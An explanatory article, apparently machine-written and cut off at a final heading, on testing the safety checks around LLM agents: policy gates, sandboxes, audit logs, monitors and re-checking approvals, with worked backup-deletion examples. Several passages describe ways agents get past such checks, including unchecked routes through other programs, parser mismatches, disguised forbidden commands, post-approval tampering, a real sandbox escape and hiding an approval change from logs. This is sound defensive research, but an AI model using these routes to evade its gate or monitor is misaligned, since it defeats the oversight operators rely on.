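# Meta-verification: checking the safety checks around LLM agents

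## The safety checks around an AI agent, and what it means to check them

Meta-verification means testing the safety checks that constrain an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests, such as running commands on a computer, editing files and sending requests to online services. The people who deploy agents add checks, such as rules on which commands may run and records of the commands that did. Organisations that rely on these checks need to find out whether they work, because the checks are also software. They can contain bugs or become outdated, and someone can forget to switch them on.

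### From the model's request to a changed file

A language model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the program around the model, which turns the model's replies into actions and decides what may run. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom, a desktop program that counts the model among its untrusted parts. It treats the model's reply as a request, and the model does not decide whether that request is carried out. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction. Instructions influence what the model tries to do, while permission rules are binding because the surrounding program enforces them.

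Suppose a company has an agent delete old files every week from a server whose disk keeps filling up. The administrator adds one rule, that the agent must never delete anything in the backups folder.

The model begins by writing a tool call, a request that the harness run a command, edit a file or use a service. Here it asks for a command that deletes log files more than ninety days old. The harness passes the request to its policy gate, the component that allows each proposed action, denies it or refers it to a person. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for embedding in other programs, writes the gate as a function:

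D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments of the call (which folder, which files), Σ for the state of the running system and P for the permission policy in force. The backups rule is one small part of P, which also includes built-in safety checks, restrictions for the particular run and the defaults of each tool. Since several rules may fit one request, the harness needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a question to the user, then allow rules. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the most restrictive matching rule applies, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Under either system, a rule against deleting backups should override a general permission to delete files. A gate can also contain a model. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a separate agent grades requests to act outside the normal limits.

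If the gate allows the command, it usually runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system places on what a running command can reach. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that permission rules are applied inside the Claude Code program before a tool runs, whereas the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the sandbox on shell commands and everything they start. The administrator could therefore protect the backups twice, with a rule in the gate and a sandbox that makes the folder unwritable.

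The harness also keeps an audit log, a lasting record of commands issued, decisions on them and their results. Before running a command that can change something, Joshi's harness logs it, so that a crash halfway through a deletion still leaves a trace. A monitor, which may be an ordinary program or another model, reviews the agent's actions during or after the work and raises alerts.

Many agents run without some of these parts. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 public agent projects, mainly through their source code. Of these, 17% ran commands on the host machine with no isolation. 40% kept no log of security events, 35% kept simple text logs, 20% kept structured records, and 5% kept records designed to reveal tampering.

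### How the backups rule can fail

A month later, some of the backups are gone. The administrator's rule is still in the settings file, unchanged. At least five things could have gone wrong.

The harness may never have loaded the rule, or may have loaded it in a form that protects nothing. A small mistake in notation can cause this. In Claude Code, a path that begins with a single slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule, not from the top of the disk. A rule for "/backups" in a user's personal settings would guard a backups folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, where the company keeps no backups. Claude Code also accepts path rules written for its Write tool but never applies them to edits, because it checks edits under a different rule name. Anthropic documents all of this, and startup warnings catch some other mistakes, such as a deny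 rule for a tool that does not exist. Still, an administrator who reads only the settings file sees a rule that looks right.

The deletion may instead have taken a route that the gate does not check. For example, the agent might start a clean-up program that the company wrote years ago. The gate inspects the request to start the program, but not the deletions the program then makes. Anthropic states that its file rules cover only the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, and it points users to the sandbox for a barrier that binds every process. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring such gaps, list 15 routes by which an agent's action can reach its effect and eight arrangements of controls along them. They class each action as checked by the control, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network filter.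 A control's coverage is the share of routes it inspects. Moving the control does not simply solve the problem, because a control in the kernel can inspect almost every action but receives little of its content, while one placed in front of the agent's tools receives the full content of fewer actions.

The gate may also have received the command but parsed it incorrectly. Joshi reports that this happened while he was developing his harness. To spare people needless questions, the harness let a short list of harmless commands run without asking, and it identified them with code written only to find a command's name. When that code and the shell (the program that interprets commands) parsed a line differently, the code could classify a command as harmless when the shell would run something else. Joshi's remedy is to let a command run without asking only if the gate parses every character as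 the shell would. He says his harness does not yet meet that standard.

A safety check that misreads its policy can permit an action the policy forbids, which is a false allow, or refuse one the policy permits, which is a false denial. A gate that refused every deletion on the server would keep the backups safe but leave the disk full. Joshi reports a change that hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review. Later testing with ordinary work found that the change also stopped the agent from reading files its projects needed. The security review had missed this because it measured only what the change blocked.

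The log may also omit the deletion or describe it falsely. In three runs out of three, when Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds, his harness immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command kept running and finished. An administrator reading such a report would conclude that the deletion had stopped in time. To catch the error, she needs ground truth, an independent record of what happened, such as the kernel's own record, which Toyoda and colleagues use. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an agent that can switch off an approval step may also be able to keep that change out of the harness's record.

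The last possibility, and the least like a bug, is that an approval was sound when given but no longer is. For example, someone approved the deletion of a folder called "old", and a colleague later moved the backups there. In the notation above, the state Σ changed while the decision stayed on file. The gap can last months, as in this example, or only the fraction of a second between the gate's approval and the start of the command. Claude Code guards against one version of this problem: when a tool opens an approved file, the program confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. Joshi ties standing permissions to leave the sandbox to the exact command, so changing one character triggers a new request. That would catch a changed command, but not an unchanged command that now deletes different files.

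### Five questions and three routines

Each of these failures yields a question that a tester can put to any safety check, and each question calls for a different test.

| Question | A test of the backups rule |
|---|---|
| Is the check loaded? | Ask the running harness, rather than the settings file, which rules are in force and which folder they name |
| Does it see the agent's actions? | Delete dummy files through the tools and programs the agent uses, and count how many deletions reach the gate |
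| Does it decide correctly? | Submit requests whose right answer is known, for backups and for ordinary logs, and count false allows and false denials |
| Does it record truthfully? | Compare the audit log with the operating system's own record of deleted files |
| Does it still hold? | Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the harness, the folders or the policy |

Proving that a safety check ran does little to show how well it works. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves to an outsider that an agent's reply passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what an agent reads, writes or does. They ran the agent and guardrail in a protected area of a cloud server, which issues a signed statement of the code that ran. When they altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement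 or the reply, verification caught every change, in 10, 100 and 100 trials respectively. This is very strong evidence that the guardrail was loaded. But one of the guardrails they tested, a model called Llama Guard 3 that labels text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

In practice, meta-verification has three standard routines.

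Startup configuration checks run before the agent does any work. The harness, or a separate program, confirms that the rules have loaded and apply to real tools and folders. It may also send a known-deny probe, a harmless test action that a working policy must refuse. Codex has a limited form of startup check. A rule's author can attach examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule.

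A command log records every command the agent issues, along with the gate's decision and the result. Preferably, it is stored where the agent cannot alter it. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what happened, and testers can compare it with ground truth.

Re-verification of permissions means checking an earlier approval again. The check can happen just before the action runs, at intervals, or after something relevant has changed. If the reasons for the approval no longer hold, the harness withdraws it or asks a person.

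These routines leave much of the table uncovered. A log written at the gate cannot list a deletion that never reached the gate, and a handful of startup examples tests only a few of the thousands of commands an agent may write. For the questions of seeing and deciding, testers need other methods, such as mutation testing, in which they deliberately add small faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. The tests need this scrutiny as much as the rules do. Joshi found that 32 recorded test baselines and six test files for one way of running his harness had been failing unnoticed. The default test run never included them, and every check that did run had passed.

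A harness that detects a broken or missing check can either fail closed, blocking actions until someone repairs the check, or fail open, letting them through. For the backups, failing closed means the disks stay full for a week.

### The agent's work and the harness around it

Checking the safety checks is separate from testing whether the agent did its job well, such as whether it freed the disk space and reported the result accurately. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) formalizes this difference by distinguishing the final output of a harness run from its trajectory, the sequence of actions that led to the output. Its auditing method compares the trajectory, together with evidence from the systems the agent touched, against the policy on who may use what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, likewise stresses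 that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

The two kinds of test can disagree completely. An agent may clear the disk and leave every backup intact even though the rule protecting backups was never loaded, because the model never tried to delete one. A year of such runs is some evidence about the model but almost none about the gate, which never received a request it should refuse. Testers therefore have to send forbidden requests themselves.

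*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses "meta-verification" differently, for a step in training an AI that checks mathematical proofs. In that step, a second evaluation tests whether the faults the checker reports really exist. This tests a judgement about a piece of work and doesn't involve limits on what an agent may do.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory and proof establish what must follow from stated assumptions. A long-standing ideal of this kind in computer security is the reference monitor, a gate that every access must pass through and that nobody can tamper with. The resulting guarantees depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, the signed statements of Jin and colleagues are only as trustworthy as the cloud provider's protection of its signing keys.

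In a controlled experiment, researchers plant a fault or issue a forbidden request, so they know the right answer beforehand and can count what the safety check misses. The count covers only the cases they thought to test. Studies of software in use show what developers have built. Wei reports how many projects keep an audit log, but not whether the logs are complete. Joshi went further and scored his own harness against a 30-item checklist. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and he left 5 untested. Because he also wrote the checklist, and a single counterexample was enough to fail an item, the result is better read as a list of real defects than as a rate to expect elsewhere.

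Incident reports prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, sometimes causing real harm. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody reports failures that go unnoticed or counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Surveys can cover many organisations at once, but they collect people's accounts of the checks they have in place, which can be sincere and still wrong. The administrator of the server with the missing backups, for example, would have sincerely answered that a rule protected them.

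## Theory and proof: what a check on a check can establish

The reference monitor, the ideal gate mentioned above, comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the report of a panel of specialists. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel studied how to stop a malicious user who already had an account. The report proposed that one mechanism check every attempt to reach a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. The administrator's rule about the backups folder would be one entry in such a list.

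### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's mechanism had to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The third requirement supports the other two. Anderson argued that there is no basis for certifying the system as secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism always runs and always decides correctly.

The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware acted as a gate by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so this gate did not cover most of the system's own operations. If we count the operating system itself as the gate during those calls, the gate contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too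 many for anyone to check completely. The old clean-up program on the administrator's server creates a similar hole.

Anderson also explained why hiring people to break in is not enough. The results of these "tiger teams" depend heavily on who is in them, and repairing the flaws they find does not show that no others remain. No known team had yet failed, but if one found nothing, the security of the system would be unknown. Anderson therefore asked for a proof that a model of the gate is secure, and then for a demonstration that the real gate corresponds to the model. The proof would still assume that the system has identified its users correctly and that the hardware works.

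### Who checks the checker?

Suppose the administrator now tests her gate every morning with a script. The script is also a program and can break. She could write a second script to test the first, but then she would need a reason to trust the second. Anderson identified a similar regress with the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions a machine runs. A faulty or sabotaged compiler can undermine a correctly designed gate, so he asked that someone certify the compiler or check its output independently.

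*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler translates Unix's login program. The other puts both additions back whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. Once this compiler is in use, the source code of both programs can be clean, and a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who runs untrusted code. He added that such flaws become harder to find at lower levels, down to the microcode inside the processor.

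One proposed stopping point is a core small enough to inspect in full. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof, so a mistake elsewhere in Lean should not let a false proof through. Thompson's argument still applies, since the kernel also depends on a compiler and a processor. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which replaces the usual policy interpreter with machine-checked code, compares its design with its closest rival and concludes, "Neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it." Moving trust to a small core still helps, because people can examine a few thousand lines far more closely than a few million.

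Another countermeasure relies on an independent compiler. David A. Wheeler called it diverse double-compiling, and an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that describes it. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of unrelated origin, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the final result should match it bit for bit. The hidden additions would go undetected only if the second compiler contained them too.

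A tester can also look for a different kind of evidence. A proof covers every case of a simplified model, while a test covers some cases of the real program, so one mistake is unlikely to invalidate both. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), which describes a policy language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), relates the project's combination of proofs and tests to the "dependability case", a collection of different sorts of evidence that a system is correct.

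These make a hidden failure less likely, because several unrelated things must go wrong at once, but none of them logically ends the regress.

An objection to all this layering is that every added check is more software, with faults of its own. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that Cedar's developers spent about six months on a working draft of the program that generates their random tests. The draft had about 5,400 lines, compared with 4,877 in the production code that evaluates Cedar policies and decides on requests when Disselkoen and colleagues counted it. Cedar's developers then had to change the generator in 39 of the next 41 months.

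How serious the objection is depends on where the new check sits. Bugs in a second gate in the agent's path can block legitimate work, and the extra code gives an attacker more to target. A test script runs outside that path. If it breaks, it may raise a false alarm, which someone investigates, or miss a fault, which leaves the gate as it was but may lead people to trust the script and stop looking. When two checks give different results, however, the difference can expose faults in either one. One of the errors that Cedar's random tests revealed was in the mathematical model used as the standard, which wrongly rejected a valid internet address.

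### How long a broken check stays broken

In practice the administrator will stop the regress somewhere, perhaps by sending the gate a known-deny probe at regular intervals and trusting the answer. She then has to decide how often to send it. Suppose the gate breaks silently, at random moments, at a rate of λ times a day. Every T days a test finds any fault, and someone repairs it at once. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 days on average. Multiplying the number of faults per day by the days each one lasts gives

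share of time broken ≈ λT/2

as long as λT is small. With λ = 0.005, or one fault in 200 days, monthly tests leave the gate broken about 7% of the time, and daily tests 0.25%.

Real tests do not notice everything. Let c be the share of faults that the regular test can notice, and suppose the others last until a thorough review every R days. The share becomes

λ[cT + (1 − c)R]/2

The table uses the same λ and, where the regular test misses some faults, a yearly review.

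| Regular test | Faults it can notice | Time the gate is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | all | about 7% |
| Daily | all | 0.25% |
| Daily | 90% | about 9% |
| Hourly | 90% | about 9% |
| Daily | 99% | about 1.2% |

A monthly test that detects every fault does better than a daily test that misses one in ten. Moving from daily to hourly tests gains almost nothing, because nearly all of the 9% comes from faults that the test can't detect at any frequency. For example, a probe that tries to delete a dummy backup with the harness's own delete tool will show that the rule failed to load, but it will never show that the clean-up program can delete the same file. The share of faults a test can detect therefore matters more than how often it runs, and mutation testing is a way to estimate that share.

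The rate of 0.005 is an illustration, and assuming a constant rate is a simplification. Software updates introduce many faults, so testing right after each update should catch them sooner than testing on fixed dates. The formula also assumes that faults occur at random, so it doesn't account for someone who could deliberately disable the gate just after a test and act before the next one.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

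The administrator might add a monitor that reviews commands after the gate has allowed them. If the gate and the monitor each miss a proportion p of forbidden actions, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss p² of them. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the proportion is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of two yes-or-no events that each have probability p. When each check misses 10%, together they miss 1% if they are independent, 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

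Shared causes of failure are easy to introduce by accident. If the gate and the monitor use the same code to find the name of a command, one parsing error will affect both. Two checks can also fail together if they rely on the same language model, or if one person wrote both from the same misunderstanding of the policy. Multiplying their separate miss rates can therefore underestimate how often both miss a forbidden action. A better estimate comes from running both checks on the same forbidden actions and counting how many get past both.

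### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a tester sends n forbidden requests and the gate refuses them all. If the gate's true miss rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It takes 300 requests without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 10,000.

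By this rule, the 100 altered replies that Jin and colleagues' verification caught would, on their own, still allow a miss rate of 3%. Confidence that the true rate is far lower comes from a different kind of evidence, the mathematics of digital signatures.

The rule also requires the probes to be representative of the requests the gate will face. Ng and colleagues give an example from property-based testing, which checks whether a stated property holds for many randomly generated inputs. A simple generator of whole numbers returns 0 half the time and otherwise runs itself again and adds 1 to the result. It can produce any whole number, but it produces one above 30 only about once in two billion tries. A million clean tests would bound the miss rate at three in a million for that mixture of inputs, but would reveal almost nothing about a bug that only large numbers trigger. Testing a gate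 with a list of simple delete commands has the same weakness if the agent writes long, compound ones.

### Cedar: proof for the model, tests for the code

Anderson did not consider testing alone sufficient, and Cedar closely follows his two-part plan. Cedar is an open-source language for writing access rules. AWS uses it to decide which tools an AI agent may call through its AgentCore service. *AutoCedar* (2026) defines a Cedar policy as a finite set of "permit" and "forbid" rules. Each rule specifies who may or may not do what to which resource, and can include conditions. The administrator would write a rule forbidding the agent to delete anything in the backups folder.

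Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a simple working model of Cedar in Lean. It has 1,673 lines, against 15,693 for the production code in Rust. They then proved in Lean that the model denies a request if any forbid rule applies or if no permit rule applies. They also proved that the order of the rules makes no difference and that every computation eventually finishes.

Another proved property concerns mistakes in the rules. When a rule's condition causes an error, such as by naming an attribute the file lacks, Cedar ignores that rule. This is cautious for a permit rule but dangerous for a prohibition. A misspelt attribute could disable the rule that protects the backups and leave a general permission to delete files in force. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks rules against a schema, which lists the kinds of people, actions and resources that exist and their attributes. Disselkoen and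 colleagues proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes this sort of type error, as long as requests also match the schema.

These theorems are about the model, but AWS runs the Rust code. To check that the two agree, the developers run millions of random policies and requests through both and look for different answers. They test each target for six hours every day. Random testing found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs found four more in the validator. One of those four could make the validator run forever. The random tests missed it because they were extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered it.

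Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. In three cases the generator did not produce an input that triggered the bug, in three it did not produce malformed input, and in three the tests never called the relevant part of the program. One of the nine was an error in how the Rust code decided whether one thing belongs to another, which a rule about files in a folder depends on. The proofs could not reveal this error because they were about the model, which was correct.

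The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on the quality of the generator. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested almost nothing. A newer generator reduced this to 9.7%. Ng and colleagues have since derived Cedar generators automatically and proved in Lean that they can produce all valid inputs and only those. They also proved facts about frequency, such as that at least 27% of the generated schemas allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, whenever the settings permit such schemas. A language model wrote the frequency proofs. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but people still need to read what the theorems state.

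### Searching the rules for mistakes

Cedar's theorems hold for any rules a customer writes, including bad ones. To examine a particular set of rules, a developer can translate it into a logical formula and give the formula to a solver, a program that tries to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If it proves that there is none, the two versions make the same decision on every possible request, which no number of test requests could establish.

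AWS offers a command-line tool that uses this method to classify a new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The tool also finds permit rules that have no effect because another rule already allows the same requests, because their conditions contradict each other, or because a forbid rule always overrides them. AgentCore applies similar reasoning to rules it drafts from plain English, and AWS says it flags those that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For the backups, the most useful analysis would be to compare the old and new policies after every edit. If someone accidentally weakened the rule, the tool would report that the new policy is more permissive.

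The translation into logic could also be wrong, so it needs checking too. *SymCert* addresses this with verified building blocks for such tools. For instance, one translates policies into formulas, and another turns the solver's answer back into a concrete request that shows the problem. Developers can use these building blocks to prove that a new analysis is faithful to Cedar's actual behaviour.

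### VeriGuard: a proved policy written by a language model

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to a policy that a language model writes for one particular agent. Their system works in two stages. Before the agent starts, a user describes a safety requirement in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a short Python program, the policy, and into a separate list of formal constraints. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. Then a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

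{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the program p runs, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In the second stage, the finished policy checks each action before the agent performs it.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on attacks that try to turn an agent against its user. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. None succeeded against VeriGuard, or against a much simpler defence that asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the simpler defence. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one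 by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about what the proof adds to security.

The proof also doesn't show that the constraints match the user's request or that the policy receives correct facts. A language model writes both the policy and the constraints from the same request, so one misreading can make both wrong in the same way, and the proof can still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the constraints. When the agent runs, a language model also extracts the facts that the policy needs, such as the name of a folder. If it extracts the wrong folder, the policy will be applied correctly to the wrong folder. On a test of rules for web tasks, between 5% and 9% of VeriGuard's refusals were false denials.

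The harness must also act on the policy's verdict. When VeriGuard only told the agent that an action broke the policy and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Adding a hard stop for the offending tool call brought the figure back to about zero.

### Contracts with probabilities

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such dependencies down as assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees and what must be true of its surroundings for the guarantee to hold. In the probabilistic version, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. A contract for the backups gate might state that the gate refuses at least 99.9% of requests to delete a backup, assuming that every such request reaches it in a form it can parse. Testers can then examine the assumption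 separately.

Their example is a care robot with three layers of control. One checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules of the care home. Another checks whether conditions in the building allow the plan. The last one controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, and the chain rule of probability gives the chance that all three hold:

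P(safe) = P(plan) × P(conditions, given plan) × P(movement, given both)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.86. The later values are conditional, so each describes how well its layer does on plans that have passed the earlier layers.

Developers often know only how reliable each layer is separately. In the example, these figures are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. At worst, the failures never coincide and add up to 23%, which leaves a 77% chance that every layer holds. At best, they overlap completely, and the chance is 90%. Shared causes raise the overall figure here because the robot is unsafe if any layer fails, so failures that happen together spoil fewer runs. They made the gate and monitor worse because a forbidden command gets past only if both miss it, which shared causes make more likely.

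All these numbers are hard to obtain for a language-model agent. Each step the agent takes depends on the previous ones, while standard statistical methods assume independent steps. Developers must also re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replace the model. For these reasons, Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a certification target "rather than deployable certificates".

### What a proof leaves open

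A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Ng and colleagues found 37 bugs while testing Strata, a system for proving properties of programs, nine of them in its specifications. Access rules have the same problem, especially when a language model translates them from ordinary language. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate 372 written requirements into executable rules. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results compiled and passed all checks and tests, compared with 50.3% for a process that broke each requirement into parts and checked them.

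The single prompt mistranslated 62.5% of the prohibitions. Often the model wrote a default of refusing access but no rule denying the forbidden action, so the file compiled cleanly but the prohibition had no effect. Other translations were too broad. For example, a permission for "the assigned nurse" could become one for every nurse. A solver will not flag that rule, because it contains no contradiction.

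Parts of a policy may also never be translated into the formal language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes translating a clinical agent's policy, which had 56 points in eight sections, into Cedar. Four sections have no Cedar rules, because applying them would require interpreting what the agent writes. The translated policy also starts with a rule that allows every action unless another rule forbids it, so Cedar's proved default of denying requests still holds but never takes effect.

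Finally, a proof about a gate's decisions applies only to requests that reach the gate. AWS states that AgentCore enforces its policies on all tool traffic routed through its gateway. Anderson required every access to go through the gate, but Cedar's proofs cannot establish this because it depends on how the agent, the gateway and the server are connected. If the old clean-up program deletes the backups without sending Cedar a request, every theorem about Cedar is still true. Testers have to measure coverage on the running system to find such a route.

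## Experiments on re-checking permission just before an action runs

Cedar's theorems are about the decision a gate makes at one moment. The facts behind that decision can change before the approved action runs, as when a colleague moved the backups into the folder called "old". A script can also change after its approval, a provider can alter what its tool does, and the approver can withdraw permission. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

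*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In five of them, an approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the content of a script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command in a different folder. Checking that the approval was still valid would not have caught those 12, so the harness also has to compare the action with what the person approved.

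### From approval to execution

Suppose the agent writes a clean-up script and asks the administrator to approve it. When she approves it, the harness computes a digest of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the script changes, and stores it with the approval. The digest has to come from the bytes that will run, because a digest of the description "delete logs older than 90 days" would stay the same if someone swapped the script.

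Just before the script runs, the harness computes the digest again and refuses to continue if it has changed. It checks that the approval is unexpired and unused, then marks it as used. It also re-checks whether the administrator has withdrawn her approval, whether the policy has changed, and whether the path still leads to the same folder.

These checks only close the gap if they happen in the same indivisible step as the action. Some of Santos-Grueiro's test services hold a lock while they check and write, so a withdrawal cannot slip in between. When one service keeps the approvals and another performs the action, a local lock cannot cover both. He has the first service issue a short-lived permit for the exact action, which the second uses up as it writes. If the permit lasts for a time τ and each machine's clock is within ε of a common time, the action can happen at most

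τ + 2ε

after the permit was issued. With a 30-second permit and clocks accurate to one second, a deletion could go ahead up to 32 seconds after issue, even if the administrator had changed her mind in the meantime.

The facts must also belong to the same approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 is for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. If a gate checks separately that some approval is live and that some approval names the current version, approval 3 satisfies the first check and approval 4 satisfies the second, although no live approval covers version 8. He proved in Lean that requiring all the facts to come from one approval prevents this, as long as the services that supply them are honest and never reuse an identifier.

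Another way to shorten the gap, proposed in *Mind the Gap* (2025), is to merge the tool that checks something with the tool that acts on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this, combined with rewritten prompts and a monitor, reduced time-of-check flaws from 12% to 8% of runs on 66 tasks. The gain is modest compared with what Santos-Grueiro gets by checking and writing in one step.

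### Jing's four roles and 313 cases

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system with four roles and measured what several of these steps contribute. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate decides whether to allow it. An executor re-checks the approval before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, the policy or the log. Actions are either ordinary command lines or structured records with a fixed operation name and full paths. The gate can judge the structured records without parsing shell commands.

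The benchmark contains 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 cases of tampering with an approved item or its approval, and 32 cases with a broken precondition, such as a missing policy file. Jing finalized the cases before running them on eight variants of the system. Five of the variants show the main steps.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Post-approval changes blocked | False denials |
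|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | – | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
| Full architecture, no byte check | 30.8% | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 0% |
| Byte check added | 30.8% | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 0% |
| Sandbox added | 7.7% | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 11.1% |

The byte check and the sandbox address different problems. Recomputing the digest made no difference to disguised attacks, because nothing in them changes after approval. The sandbox accounted for all of the last drop in attack success, from 30.8% to 7.7%, but did not help against changes made after approval.

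Jing's first executor checked a digest of the intended action but not of the file. In a test that ran the files, two of seven altered ones deleted a decoy. Once the executor checked the file's bytes, none of the seven ran. An early version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The executor itself now records each use, so a failure elsewhere cannot leave a used approval looking unused.

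The gate refused none of the normal tasks. The false denials occurred because the gate and the sandbox have different rules about where the agent may write. For example, the gate permits writing to the temporary folder, but the sandbox permits writing only to the session's working folder. Administrators could remove some of these denials by giving both controls the same list of folders.

### A simulated sandbox and a real one

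The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, using a copy of the system. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation was wrong about which commands would succeed, even though the two rates are close. It predicted five successes among the 94, and none of them was among the five that occurred. For the 66 usable commands alone, it predicted a rate of 3.0%.

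Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one was hard to interpret because of files the agent had left behind, and one was a real escape that deleted a decoy outside the workspace. The simulation was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks a command from writing somewhere also blocks it from deleting there, which was not always true. A tester who compared only the two percentages would have concluded that the simulation worked.

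Jing then ran the same commands with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the command ran only when the sandbox was off, and the reverse never happened. This is much better evidence for the sandbox's contribution than the simulation was.

### Four defects, and what one author can show

Jing found four defects in the implementation by running tests, not by reviewing the design. One was that the gate computed a digest of the wrong thing, and another was that approvals could be reused. A third lost log entries when several processes wrote at once. The fourth was an undefined variable that made two parts of the gate crash on every request. The program treated each crash as a denial, so the gate seemed stricter than it was, and the overall figures did not show that those parts were broken.

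One person wrote the gate, the test cases and the expected answers, and tested everything on one Windows computer. The tests may therefore overlook the same problems as the gate, and 7.7% is a poor guide to the miss rate of other systems. There were also only 31 tampering cases. Even if they were a random sample, blocking 28 of them would be consistent with a true blocking rate anywhere from 75% to 97%.

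The comparisons between neighbouring variants are more convincing, because Jing ran the same cases with and without a single mechanism. The defects are even more convincing, because a test that deletes a decoy file the gate should have protected demonstrates a defect regardless of who wrote the test. Design review found none of these defects, but this is weaker evidence against reviews, since a second reviewer might have found some.

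### Leaving the decision to the model

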